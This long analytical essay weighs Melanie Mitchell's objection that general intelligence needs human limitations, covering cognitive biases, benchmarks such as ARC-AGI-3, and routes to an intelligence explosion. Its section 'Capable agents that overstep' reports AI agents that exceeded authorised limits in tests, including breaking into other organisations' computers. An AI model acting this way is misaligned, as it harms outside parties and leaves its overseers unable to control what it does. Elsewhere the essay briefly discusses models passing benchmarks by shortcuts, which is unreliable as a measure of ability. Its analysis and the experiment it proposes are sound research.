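Some abilities look essential to intelligence only because every human needs them. People solve hard problems by setting subgoals, such as finishing one side of a Rubik's cube before the rest. A powerful enough computer can plan the whole solution without them. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 moves are enough to solve the cube from any position, while the fastest human methods take about 50. Expert Go players found some of the moves of AI programs alien, because the programs played for small advantages many moves ahead rather than for any subgoal a person could recognise.

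Griffiths concludes that machines without our limits may lack some traits we associate with human intelligence, but would still be intelligent in a different way. This is evidence against the strict reading of the objection, because a machine with more memory or experience has less need for a bias that exists only because human brains are small or human lives are short.

Mitchell could reply that the limits make people's intelligence general. A list of the shortest solutions to a Rubik's cube is no help with any other puzzle, while a person who has learned to set subgoals can use the same method to plan a wedding. A machine that never ran short of memory might have no reason to look for general methods. Good's account of meaning as a way to save space supports this reply. But engineers can impose limits on a machine where they are useful. Developers of neural networks already penalise large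 connection strengths during training because this discourages overfitting. A machine can therefore benefit from a restriction while it learns without having a short life or a small memory.

Machines, like people, are also limited by scarce data in some sciences. Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology, and AI research is partly like this because a large training run is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. A machine working on such problems needs inductive biases, which are assumptions that favour some conclusions before it has seen the evidence.

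A machine could acquire biases by metalearning, which trains a system on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. The system learns each task from a little data, and an outer process then adjusts the system's starting point to improve its performance on the next tasks. Griffiths compares this process to evolution, which prepares a gazelle to run soon after birth. The resulting biases would suit the machine's tasks and might be quite unlike ours.

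### No method is best at everything

The no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, shows why every learner needs some bias. Suppose a learner sees the first three digits of a four-digit sequence of zeros and ones and has to predict the last. A rule that repeats the third digit is right for eight of the 16 possible sequences, and so is a rule that predicts the opposite. Any other rule is also right for eight, because each three-digit opening is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. Averaged over all possible sequences, no rule does better than guessing. A learner can do better only if some sequences are more common than others and it favours those.

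The theorem therefore rules out a "pure" intelligence that learns without any assumptions, and Mitchell is right to be suspicious of that idea. But it doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms people at every problem they actually face, because the real world is far more regular than one picked at random from all conceivable worlds. Unsupported objects fall, for example, and tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's. A machine that made better use of such regularities than people do would have better biases, and the theorem doesn't limit how much better they could be.

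The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) made a similar claim about minds in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. His law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others." He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence and that adding neurons or transistors will not produce it. In his view, evolution combined many specialised programs, such as ones for understanding objects, places and facial expressions. Each is an "idiot savant", but together they are competent over a much wider area, though never over everything.

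Someone still has to make the programs work together. A mind needs to know which program to trust in each situation, and programs that store information differently need a way to share it. Tooby recalls being stuck halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his terror of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety.

Tooby's law is a generalisation about how evolution built minds, and the no free lunch theorem doesn't prove it. Learning arithmetic doesn't make anyone worse at recognising faces. Two skills interfere with each other only if they compete for the same resources or require different responses to the same situation. A machine with more resources can reduce the competition. Language models also fit poorly with his claim about master algorithms, since much the same training method teaches one model to translate, write code and solve equations. He could answer that training creates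 specialised parts inside the model, but nobody had to design those parts one by one.

Tooby does not think human ability is the limit. He writes that evolution has tried only a tiny proportion of the possible programs, and that engineers could build others that detect relationships nobody has noticed. An ultraintelligent machine could be a large collection of such programs. It would still have blind spots, but Good's definition requires only that it far surpass people at what people can do.

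### Biases that work in groups

Mitchell's evolutionary argument is that biases may have helped people live in groups. The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber gave the most detailed version of this idea in 2011, arguing that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge the arguments others make. This would explain confirmation bias, the habit of looking for reasons to support what one already believes. The habit handicaps someone thinking alone, but in a debate it divides the work, because each side makes its own best case and then judges the other's.

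Their evidence includes a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people look for confirmation and choose E and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break the rule. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, only 9% of people who worked alone solved a version of this puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

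Groups do well at the puzzle partly because anyone who sees why the 7 matters can prove it to the others. Discussion helps less when nobody can prove the answer. It also depends on disagreement to correct errors, since people who already agree often talk one another into more extreme views.

A machine could get the benefit of disagreement without a permanent bias. A developer can tell one copy of a model to defend a plan and another to attack it, and neither has to keep its position afterwards. However, the copies may share errors, which debate between them will not reveal. Criticism is also useless to a reasoner that doesn't act on it, which was one of the failings of Kirgis and colleagues' research agents.

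Mercier and Sperber's theory fits with Griffiths's point about communication. People have to persuade one another because they can't copy a lifetime of experience into each other's brains. Machines that could share everything they had learned would have less need to argue about what the evidence was, though they might still interpret it differently.

### Biases in language models

Language models answer some questions with the same biases as people. In the largest comparison so far, *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios, which the researchers turned into thousands of multiple-choice questions by changing the details. In one example, someone reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstate highways last year and then has to guess the state's population. More than 20 million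 people live there, so an answer in the hundreds of thousands shows anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first number mentioned.

The models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%, and larger models tended to do better. On questions about framing, which test whether rewording the same facts changes the model's choice, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave biased answers 18% of the time, compared with 74% for Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model from the same family. But on confirmation bias, both gave biased answers only about 1% of the time. The strength of the overall effect of size is unclear, because Knipper and colleagues write in the abstract that larger size can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but in the introduction that it reduces bias by "up to 39.5%".

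Some of the answers that count as biased may be sensible. In another example, one person wears overalls and boots, the other wears a shirt and dress trousers, and the model has to say which is the therapist and which is the electrician. Knipper and colleagues count it as a bias to pick the smartly dressed person as the therapist, because they consider either equally likely. But clothes are evidence of a person's job, and Bayes' rule requires a good reasoner to use that evidence. If many test questions are like this one, a model could become more intelligent without its score improving.

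In a more recent review, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) conclude that models amplify human biases in judging people and social situations, and that the problem gets worse from one generation of models to the next. They think the training meant to make models behave well is partly the cause. This doesn't directly contradict Knipper and colleagues, who tested mostly different biases and compared large models with small ones. A newer model might resist a misleading number better than its predecessor and still judge people less fairly. But the review's findings mean that nobody can assume biases will disappear as models improve.

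Biases in language models also do not show that intelligence requires biases. *CogBias* (2026), a study that measures four families of biases, attributes them to statistical patterns in the training data. Human shortcuts come from evolution and limited resources, so a model can copy a person's mistake without having the limitation that caused it. The researchers also tried to weaken the biases by altering the models' internal activity. This worked only in part, and the trade-offs differed between families. They did not test models that reason at length before answering, which have more opportunity to notice a mistake.

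## How general today's AI systems are

Today's AI systems have no bodies and never sleep, so their abilities are evidence about Mitchell's objection. If she is right, a machine without human limitations would be a "narrow savant", brilliant at a few things and hopeless at the rest, and no machine could have general ability without humanlike common sense and judgement. In her 2019 essay, she wrote that generally intelligent AI was many decades, if not centuries, away.

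The evidence is ambiguous because language models learn from human writing. If they turn out to have broad abilities, Mitchell can answer that the breadth came from people, though the models would have acquired it without living a human life.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short video games that measures how well people and machines cope with something new (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and has to find out by experiment what each key does, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so general knowledge is little help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

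Machines get more credit for solving a level in fewer moves:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the typical number of moves among people who completed the level, and a is the number the machine took. If people need 10 moves and the machine needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 40, it scores about 6%. A machine that tries everything therefore scores very low, and the foundation stops it once it has used five times as many moves as people typically need.

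Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A model that matched people on only the first level of every game would score 6.7%. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April version of the foundation's paper.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that everyone can. It tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. For many of the games, six or more did.

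### Astra's scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model had scored 62.7% with the standard harness on games that the foundation keeps private. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

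It also needed fewer moves than people on 96% of levels when it had OpenAI's context management, and on average it used about half as many. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, even when machines could finish the games. The comparison makes people look slightly more efficient than they are, since it leaves out anyone who failed to complete the level.

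Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, in which one line might record the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so the trial doesn't show whether Astra or people play better. But it is a clear case of a machine learning something new and then applying a computer's precision to it, the combination Mitchell doubted.

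It is debatable which of the two scores better measures Astra's generality. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness. The software around the model therefore mattered more than the reasoning effort. However, this software seems mainly to have kept Astra from losing its earlier reasoning, and a person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also play badly.

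OpenAI had made a similar point in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games when the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its scores substantially, so low scores earlier in the year may have understated what the models could do. But the models also improved. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

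Astra's play was still expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for finishing. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and a definite end, which most of life lacks.

### Office work and picture puzzles

OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of everyday computer work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on it at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra learns strange games in fewer moves than people, but it is still some way from a perfect score at using ordinary software.

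AI systems have had more trouble with simple picture puzzles. Mitchell's research group tested OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini on puzzles that show how a few coloured grids change and ask for the same change to a new grid. Each puzzle depends on one basic idea, such as the difference between inside and outside. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in 2025, Mitchell writes that the models were "all quite bad" at the puzzles when they received them as images. They did much better when the researchers replaced each colour with a number. Sometimes a model stated the right rule but got the size of the grid wrong.

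Newer models may see better than these did. But in February 2026 Chilson and Schwitzgebel still listed reliably interpreting everyday scenes among the tasks that are hard for AI systems but effortless for people.

### Passing a test without the ability

Critics argue that a system can score highly on a test without having the ability the test is named after. Mitchell's favourite example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A panel of investigators decided in 1904 that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed.

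AI systems have found comparable shortcuts. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, partly because photographs of the malignant ones more often had a ruler in them. She also says GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. It had probably seen many of the earlier problems in training.

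One way to detect a shortcut is to change the question so that the shortcut no longer works. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", but with the alphabet reordered or the letters replaced by symbols. People solved these about as well as the originals, while the models did substantially worse.

Another way to test a model is to ask for its reasoning. When the models in Mitchell's grid experiment produced the right grid from the numbers, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their other rules relied on arithmetic with the colour codes, which has nothing to do with the picture. A model that relies on such a rule may fail when the codes change. Still, 70% is too high to dismiss the models' success as a trick.

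If ARC-AGI-3's games stayed private, Astra can't have passed by memorising the answers, but a developer could still take a shortcut by training a model on millions of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier grid puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual colour code, although the instructions never mentioned that code.

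Liew (2026) concluded in *Explore Before You Solve* that strategies requiring no intelligence, such as repeatedly pressing one key, were enough for all 25 public games. This doesn't explain Astra's score on the private games, which the foundation made harder and deliberately different. The foundation also aimed to exclude any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. Luck and memory are therefore poor explanations for the score, but outsiders can't rule out practice on similar games without knowing what OpenAI trained the model on.

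*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues more generally that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence, because each benchmark tests particular abilities under controlled conditions. It is partly a reply to Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who think general intelligence in machines has already arrived. According to Daily Nous, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say we can still recognise clear cases. For example, a person has general intelligence, but a pocket calculator doesn't, even if it is very good at arithmetic.

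### What Mitchell says now

In *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, an interview with Nordell (2025), Mitchell said that today's AI would have been unimaginable in the 1980s, because nobody thought machines could get so much knowledge and ability "from just language". She also said that two-year-olds can still do some things machines can't.

Her recent criticism is mostly about how different AI systems are from people. According to *AI sounds smart but still doesn't understand* (2026), radio station KPCW's summary of a March interview, she thinks AI still lacks common sense, self-awareness and a grounding in the real world. In August she discussed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) why AI doesn't think or reason as humans do.

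She also argues in The Yale Review that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks, because people have to see how one task affects another and adapt when something unexpected happens. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. This is a good reason not to infer that a machine that scores well on a test could do the work of the people who take it.

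But these criticisms don't support the prediction that machines would be narrow savants. Mitchell now calls AI "jagged", meaning it does very well at some problems and fails at others that seem similar to people. A jagged system can still have a wide range of abilities. The same kind of model can learn an unfamiliar game, prove a theorem, write software and operate an office program, so "narrow" no longer describes it well.

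Her forecast of many decades or centuries also looks much too cautious, though people who set a high enough bar for general intelligence can still defend it.

### Strange intelligence

Other critics deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Kevin Kelly argued this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium several years before ChatGPT. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make squirrels cleverer than people in general. Kelly thinks that minds combine many kinds of thinking in different proportions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects an intelligence explosion to be more like the Cambrian explosion, in which many new kinds of animal appeared, than like a nuclear explosion.

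He also thinks that no machine will be better than people at everything, because engineers always have to trade one strength for another. Industrial machines can outrun and outlift us, but none can do everything an average person does. This argument resembles Tooby's law and has the same weakness, since a machine with far more resources than a brain could still be better than people at every task. A language model can also use specialist programs, as Astra did when it wrote its own.

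Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of combining them into one score is arbitrary. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because an AI system can be better than any human at one task and then make a mistake that hardly any human would make.

Suppose that we score a person and two machines from 0 to 100 on three abilities:

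| | Mathematics | Memory | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Machine A | 95 | 90 | 40 |
| Machine B | 95 | 90 | 85 |

If all three abilities count equally, Machine A averages 75 and the person 60. If judgement counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, the person averages 67 and Machine A about 51. The scores don't determine which weights are right, so it makes little sense to ask whether Machine A is more intelligent than the person. Machine B is ahead whatever the weights are.

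Good's definition therefore still holds despite the criticism, because we can judge whether a machine surpasses people in all intellectual activities without giving it an overall score. But one serious weakness is enough to disqualify a machine, as poor judgement disqualifies Machine A. The definition also depends on what counts as an intellectual activity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that making sense of a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and that it is unclear whether this should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles. They expect people to remain better than machines at some things for as long as human minds work differently from machines.

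The charge of narrowness is weaker. On this view, every mind is narrow in some ways, including ours. People can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and optical illusions fool us even when we know about them, yet nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence. An odd mistake by an AI system isn't enough to show that it lacks general intelligence either. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, describes chatbots as savants that are far less narrow than a chess program. The word "savant" fits today's systems, but "narrow" doesn't.

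People who are impressed by ARC-AGI-3 should be cautious for the same reason. One excellent score doesn't prove that a machine has general intelligence, just as one odd failure doesn't prove that it lacks it. Repeated failures at many related tasks are better evidence of a lack, particularly if the tasks matter for what the machine is supposed to do.

### Capable agents that overstep

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what the companies had authorised, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

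These incidents seem to count against Mitchell's view that general ability requires humanlike judgement. The agents were highly capable, but they broke into another company's computers during a test, which a sensible employee wouldn't do.

Mitchell could reply that the agents behaved badly because they lack common sense, and that they are therefore not yet generally intelligent. She told Nordell that trustworthy, morally thoughtful intelligence might be impossible without a body. Even the instruction "do no harm" depends heavily on context, since a vaccination hurts a child for the child's own good. She wasn't sure how a machine could learn such subtle concepts without acting in the world, but added, "I don't think we know yet."

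This reply is reasonable as long as she doesn't make good judgement part of the definition of general intelligence. If she did, no machine could prove her wrong, and her claim would no longer be a reason to doubt that Good's machine is possible. Knowing what people would object to is an intellectual activity, so Good's machine would have to excel at it. But a machine could know what people would object to without acting on that knowledge, a distinction that matters in the debate over the orthogonality thesis.

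The incidents alone don't show whether the agents failed to realise that people would object or realised it and carried on. Training that rewards success could produce either fault. The behaviour seems to depend on the situation. ARC Prize let Astra run code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, and saw no evidence that the model tried to break out.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give an agent many long and unfamiliar jobs, each with a limit that any sensible person would assume. For example, the agent might come across a colleague's password that would make the work easier. The researchers would measure how well it did the jobs, whether it respected the limits, and whether it could say in a separate conversation what the employer would object to. They would also have to give people the same jobs for comparison, since employees sometimes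 use colleagues' passwords too.

| Result | What it would mean for Mitchell's prediction |
|---|---|
| The agent fails at many jobs and can't predict objections | It supports her, because breadth and common sense are missing together |
| It matches skilled people at the jobs but can't predict objections | It is strong evidence against her, because the agent has general ability without common sense |
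| It matches skilled people and predicts objections, but ignores them | General ability may need common sense, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour |
| It matches skilled people, predicts objections and respects them | It fits her prediction, but doesn't prove that the judgement was necessary |

The agents of 2026 don't fit neatly into any row because they can do many kinds of work but are still worse than skilled people at some of it, such as deciding which research ideas to pursue. Language models can usually explain why a break-in would be wrong, which suggests that the agents ignored an objection they could have predicted. But noticing, many hours into a job, that the next step would be a break-in is harder than answering a direct question about one.

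## Whether a machine with human limitations could still start an explosion

Suppose Mitchell is right in the strictest sense, and every general intelligence must have emotions, biases and bodily needs like ours. Nobody could then build the "pure" intelligence she criticises. But the owners of a machine with all these limitations could still run it on faster chips, copy it a million times or give it a robot body. They could also build something too narrow for the objection to apply. Any of these might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

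*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three ways he thinks a mind could greatly outdo ours. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. The guide compares these to baking cakes faster, baking more of them and baking better ones.

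Mitchell's objection applies mainly to quality superintelligence. Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so many fast but ordinary minds might produce the quality kind. On the strict reading of the objection, though, quality superintelligence may be impossible, and an explosion could only consist of more and faster minds of roughly human quality.

### A humanlike mind, run faster

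A humanlike mind running 100 times faster than a person would do nearly two years' thinking in a week. It might still lose its temper and need sleep, but it would get the equivalent of eight hours' sleep in less than five minutes.

Such a machine would have only what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", which may not be enough to meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. But this version of the argument keeps Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Instead of ultraintelligence, it assumes only that minds with human limitations can improve machines, which they have been doing for decades.

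This route to an explosion is possible on the human and functional readings of the objection. On the strict reading, it is possible only if slowness isn't one of the limitations that a general intelligence must have. Mitchell includes slowness in her list, but it is hard to see why the same train of thought would be less intelligent if it ran faster.

Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which machines get faster without getting any more intelligent, an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that human-level machines design computer chips, and that doubling the speed of a chip takes them two years of their own thinking time. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run on the new chips, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

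2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On these assumptions, speed would grow without limit within four years, but only if making a faster chip takes nothing but thought. If each doubling also needed six months in a factory, the time between doublings would never fall below six months. Ten doublings would then take about nine years instead of just under four. The machines would still become about a thousand times faster, unless they reached a physical limit first.

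### Many copies

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading company's computers could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

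This route is open even on the strict reading, because a mind can be copied without removing its limitations. Each copy could be as slow and biased as a person. The route also doesn't depend on Good's guess that "double the cost" would turn an ordinary machine into an ultraintelligent one, since twice the money would buy twice as many ordinary machines.

No single copy would meet Good's definition, but the whole group might. Large companies already outdo any individual at some intellectual work, such as designing an airliner, but not at everything. For example, a committee probably wouldn't write better poems than the best poet.

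Adding copies of a machine helps less than speeding it up when a job is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Copies of the same mind also tend to have the same blind spots.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms could together increase AI research effort a hundred billion times in a decade, or slightly more than tenfold a year. Progress would increase by much less if researchers duplicated one another's work. If progress rose only with the square root of effort, ten times as many researchers would achieve about 3.2 times as much.

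Whether this would lead to continuing acceleration depends on the returns to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates above the threshold for three areas of AI research, but warn that the data are limited.

### A supplied body and whole brain emulation

If general intelligence needs a body, engineers could give a machine one, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world. The most thorough version of this idea is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to behave much as that person would.

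Chalmers argues that emulation is possible because the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws, and engineers can in principle simulate any such system. Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that an ordinary computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that both views still allow the brain to be mechanical, so people could build an artificial system that uses the same processes as the brain.

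The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, calls such a model an "em" and tries to work out what a world full of them would be like. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. With artificial eyes, ears and hands, Hanson told Gizmodo, an em could do tasks as well as the original person. He expects at most about a thousand scanned brains to be enough to populate this world with billions of copies, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*.

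An em would have a person's fears and biases, so this route is open even on the strict reading, at least if ems run at human speed. It also avoids the problem Mitchell raises, because a working em would combine the breadth of a human mind with a computer's ease of copying without anyone having to separate intelligence from emotion.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and a scan of its neurons might leave out something essential. Hormones and signals from the heart and gut also affect how people think, so an emulation might have to include much of the body. That would make the task larger but not obviously impossible.

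A very fast em would also have trouble with an ordinary robot body. Hanson expects some ems to run up to a thousand times faster than people. To an em at that speed, a robot arm that took a second to lift a cup would seem to take nearly 17 minutes. Hanson imagines ems living in virtual cities that could keep up with them, but they would still have to wait for anything that happened outside.

Hanson's forecast of how fast the em economy would grow is less secure than his account of what ems could do, because it predicts a third change in the growth rate from only two earlier ones, which is very little evidence. In Angle Journal (2015), he argues that the changes from foraging to farming and from farming to industry each made the economy grow more than a hundred times faster. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so another change of that size would cut that to less than two months.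 He expects a month or less.

Emulation also leaves a gap in Good's argument. Chalmers points out that making an emulation more accurate makes it more faithful to the original brain, not more intelligent. Emulations could still think faster or work in large groups, and engineers could change some of the connections in a copy and see what happened. But Good's series of ever more intelligent machines can't begin until somebody finds a change that makes the copy more intelligent.

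### A machine that is good only at designing AI

Mitchell's objection is about general intelligence, so it may not apply to a system that can only design AI. Chalmers shows that an explosion needs only some ability, G, that meets three conditions:

1. An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create a system that has more of G than they do.
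3. A large enough increase in G brings some increase in another ability that people care about.

G might be programming ability, and the other might be some kind of scientific reasoning. If each system has 10% more of G than the one that made it, G increases more than a hundredfold after 49 generations.

This route doesn't start with Good's ultraintelligent machine, but it keeps his premise about design and his series of improving machines. It is possible under all three readings of the objection, as long as designing AI doesn't require general intelligence. That is uncertain, because general intelligence may be needed to choose which ideas to pursue, which was the main weakness of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

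Even if a narrow system keeps improving, it might get better only at programming. Chalmers answers that it wouldn't need other abilities itself, only the ability to create systems that have them. The people who programmed Deep Blue, for example, couldn't have beaten Kasparov at chess.

But Deep Blue's programmers could easily tell whether they had succeeded, because a chess program either wins or loses. A designer without common sense would find it much harder to tell whether its successor had it. Chan and colleagues similarly note that AI agents can quickly test many changes to AI software, while progress in fields such as biology may depend on slow and costly experiments.

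### What faster thinking can't speed up

The strongest reply to all four routes is that research takes more than thought. Cells take time to grow, and factories take time to build. Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If a fraction f of research time can't go any faster, and the rest goes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose that physical experiments take up 20% of research time and nobody can speed them up, while thinking takes up the other 80%. If researchers think 100 times faster, that 80% shrinks to 0.8%, and the work takes 20.8% as long as before. Research is then about 4.8 times faster. Even instantaneous thought would make it only 5 times faster.

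| Time that nobody can hurry | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instantaneous thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

Research that went five times faster would complete a decade's work in two years. This would be a dramatic change, but a single increase in pace, and further improvements in thinking would add almost nothing. For an explosion of the kind Good described, the share of research time that better thinking cannot shorten must be very small or keep shrinking.

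Running experiments in parallel can reduce the time they add to a project. Suppose a project needs 80 days of thinking and 20 one-day experiments. If researchers think 100 times faster and run ten experiments at once, the thinking takes 0.8 days and the experiments take two, so the project goes about 36 times faster. But this works only if they can choose each batch in advance. If every experiment depends on the result of the last, running them together saves no time, and choosing them by guessing the earlier results wastes some of the effort.

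Simulation can replace some experiments. Engineers can test a circuit on a computer before anyone makes it, because they know the relevant physics well. Nobody can simulate a new drug's effects on a whole person nearly as reliably. A simulation's accuracy depends on the knowledge used to build it, so simulation is least useful for subjects that scientists understand poorly.

AI research has an advantage here because most of its experiments already run on computers, but Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can still last three months or more. Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding more efficient training methods. They can also test ideas on small models and predict how larger ones will behave. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions, but they find no direct evidence of how much long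 processes would slow an explosion.

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same mixture of tasks, whereas researchers can often do more of what is easy and less of what is slow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this in a model where only people can do some of the tasks. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity has an upper limit:

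upper limit = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of human labour, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ, which here lies between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. If AI can do 80% of tasks and σ is close to 0, the limit is about 5 times L, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the limit rises to 25 times L. If σ stays at 0.5 and AI can do 99% of tasks, the limit rises to 10,000 times L.

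Bottlenecks always limit how fast research can go, but the limit may be too high to prevent an explosion. Nobody knows how high it is in AI research.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader case against an explosion in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, and later created the puzzles that developed into the ARC benchmarks. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

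Chollet mainly argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He doubts that a human brain put into an octopus would survive for more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. Yudkowsky replies that people sitting at a console could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes. This is a good reply to the claim that a mind can work only with the body it evolved for. But pilots grew up with bodies, so their example doesn't show that a mind could do without a body.

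Chollet also points out that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that evolution relies on whatever is always present. The visual cortex needs light during childhood to develop properly, but if many of our ancestors had grown up in the dark, it might have evolved to develop without it. The need for culture may likewise be a fact about humans rather than about every possible mind.

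His example of a machine that needed no culture is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human. This shows that a machine can rediscover and surpass centuries of human knowledge. But Go has fixed rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games perfectly, which no one can do for medicine or politics.

Chollet goes further and denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, partly because of the no free lunch theorem. Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to show that some methods are nevertheless more general than others. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well with only one kind of coin. A better rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of heads as:

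(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After four heads in a row, the rule gives 5/6. It can estimate the bias of any coin, but it can't detect that a coin alternates between heads and tails. A person can, so the person is more general still, without being best at every conceivable problem.

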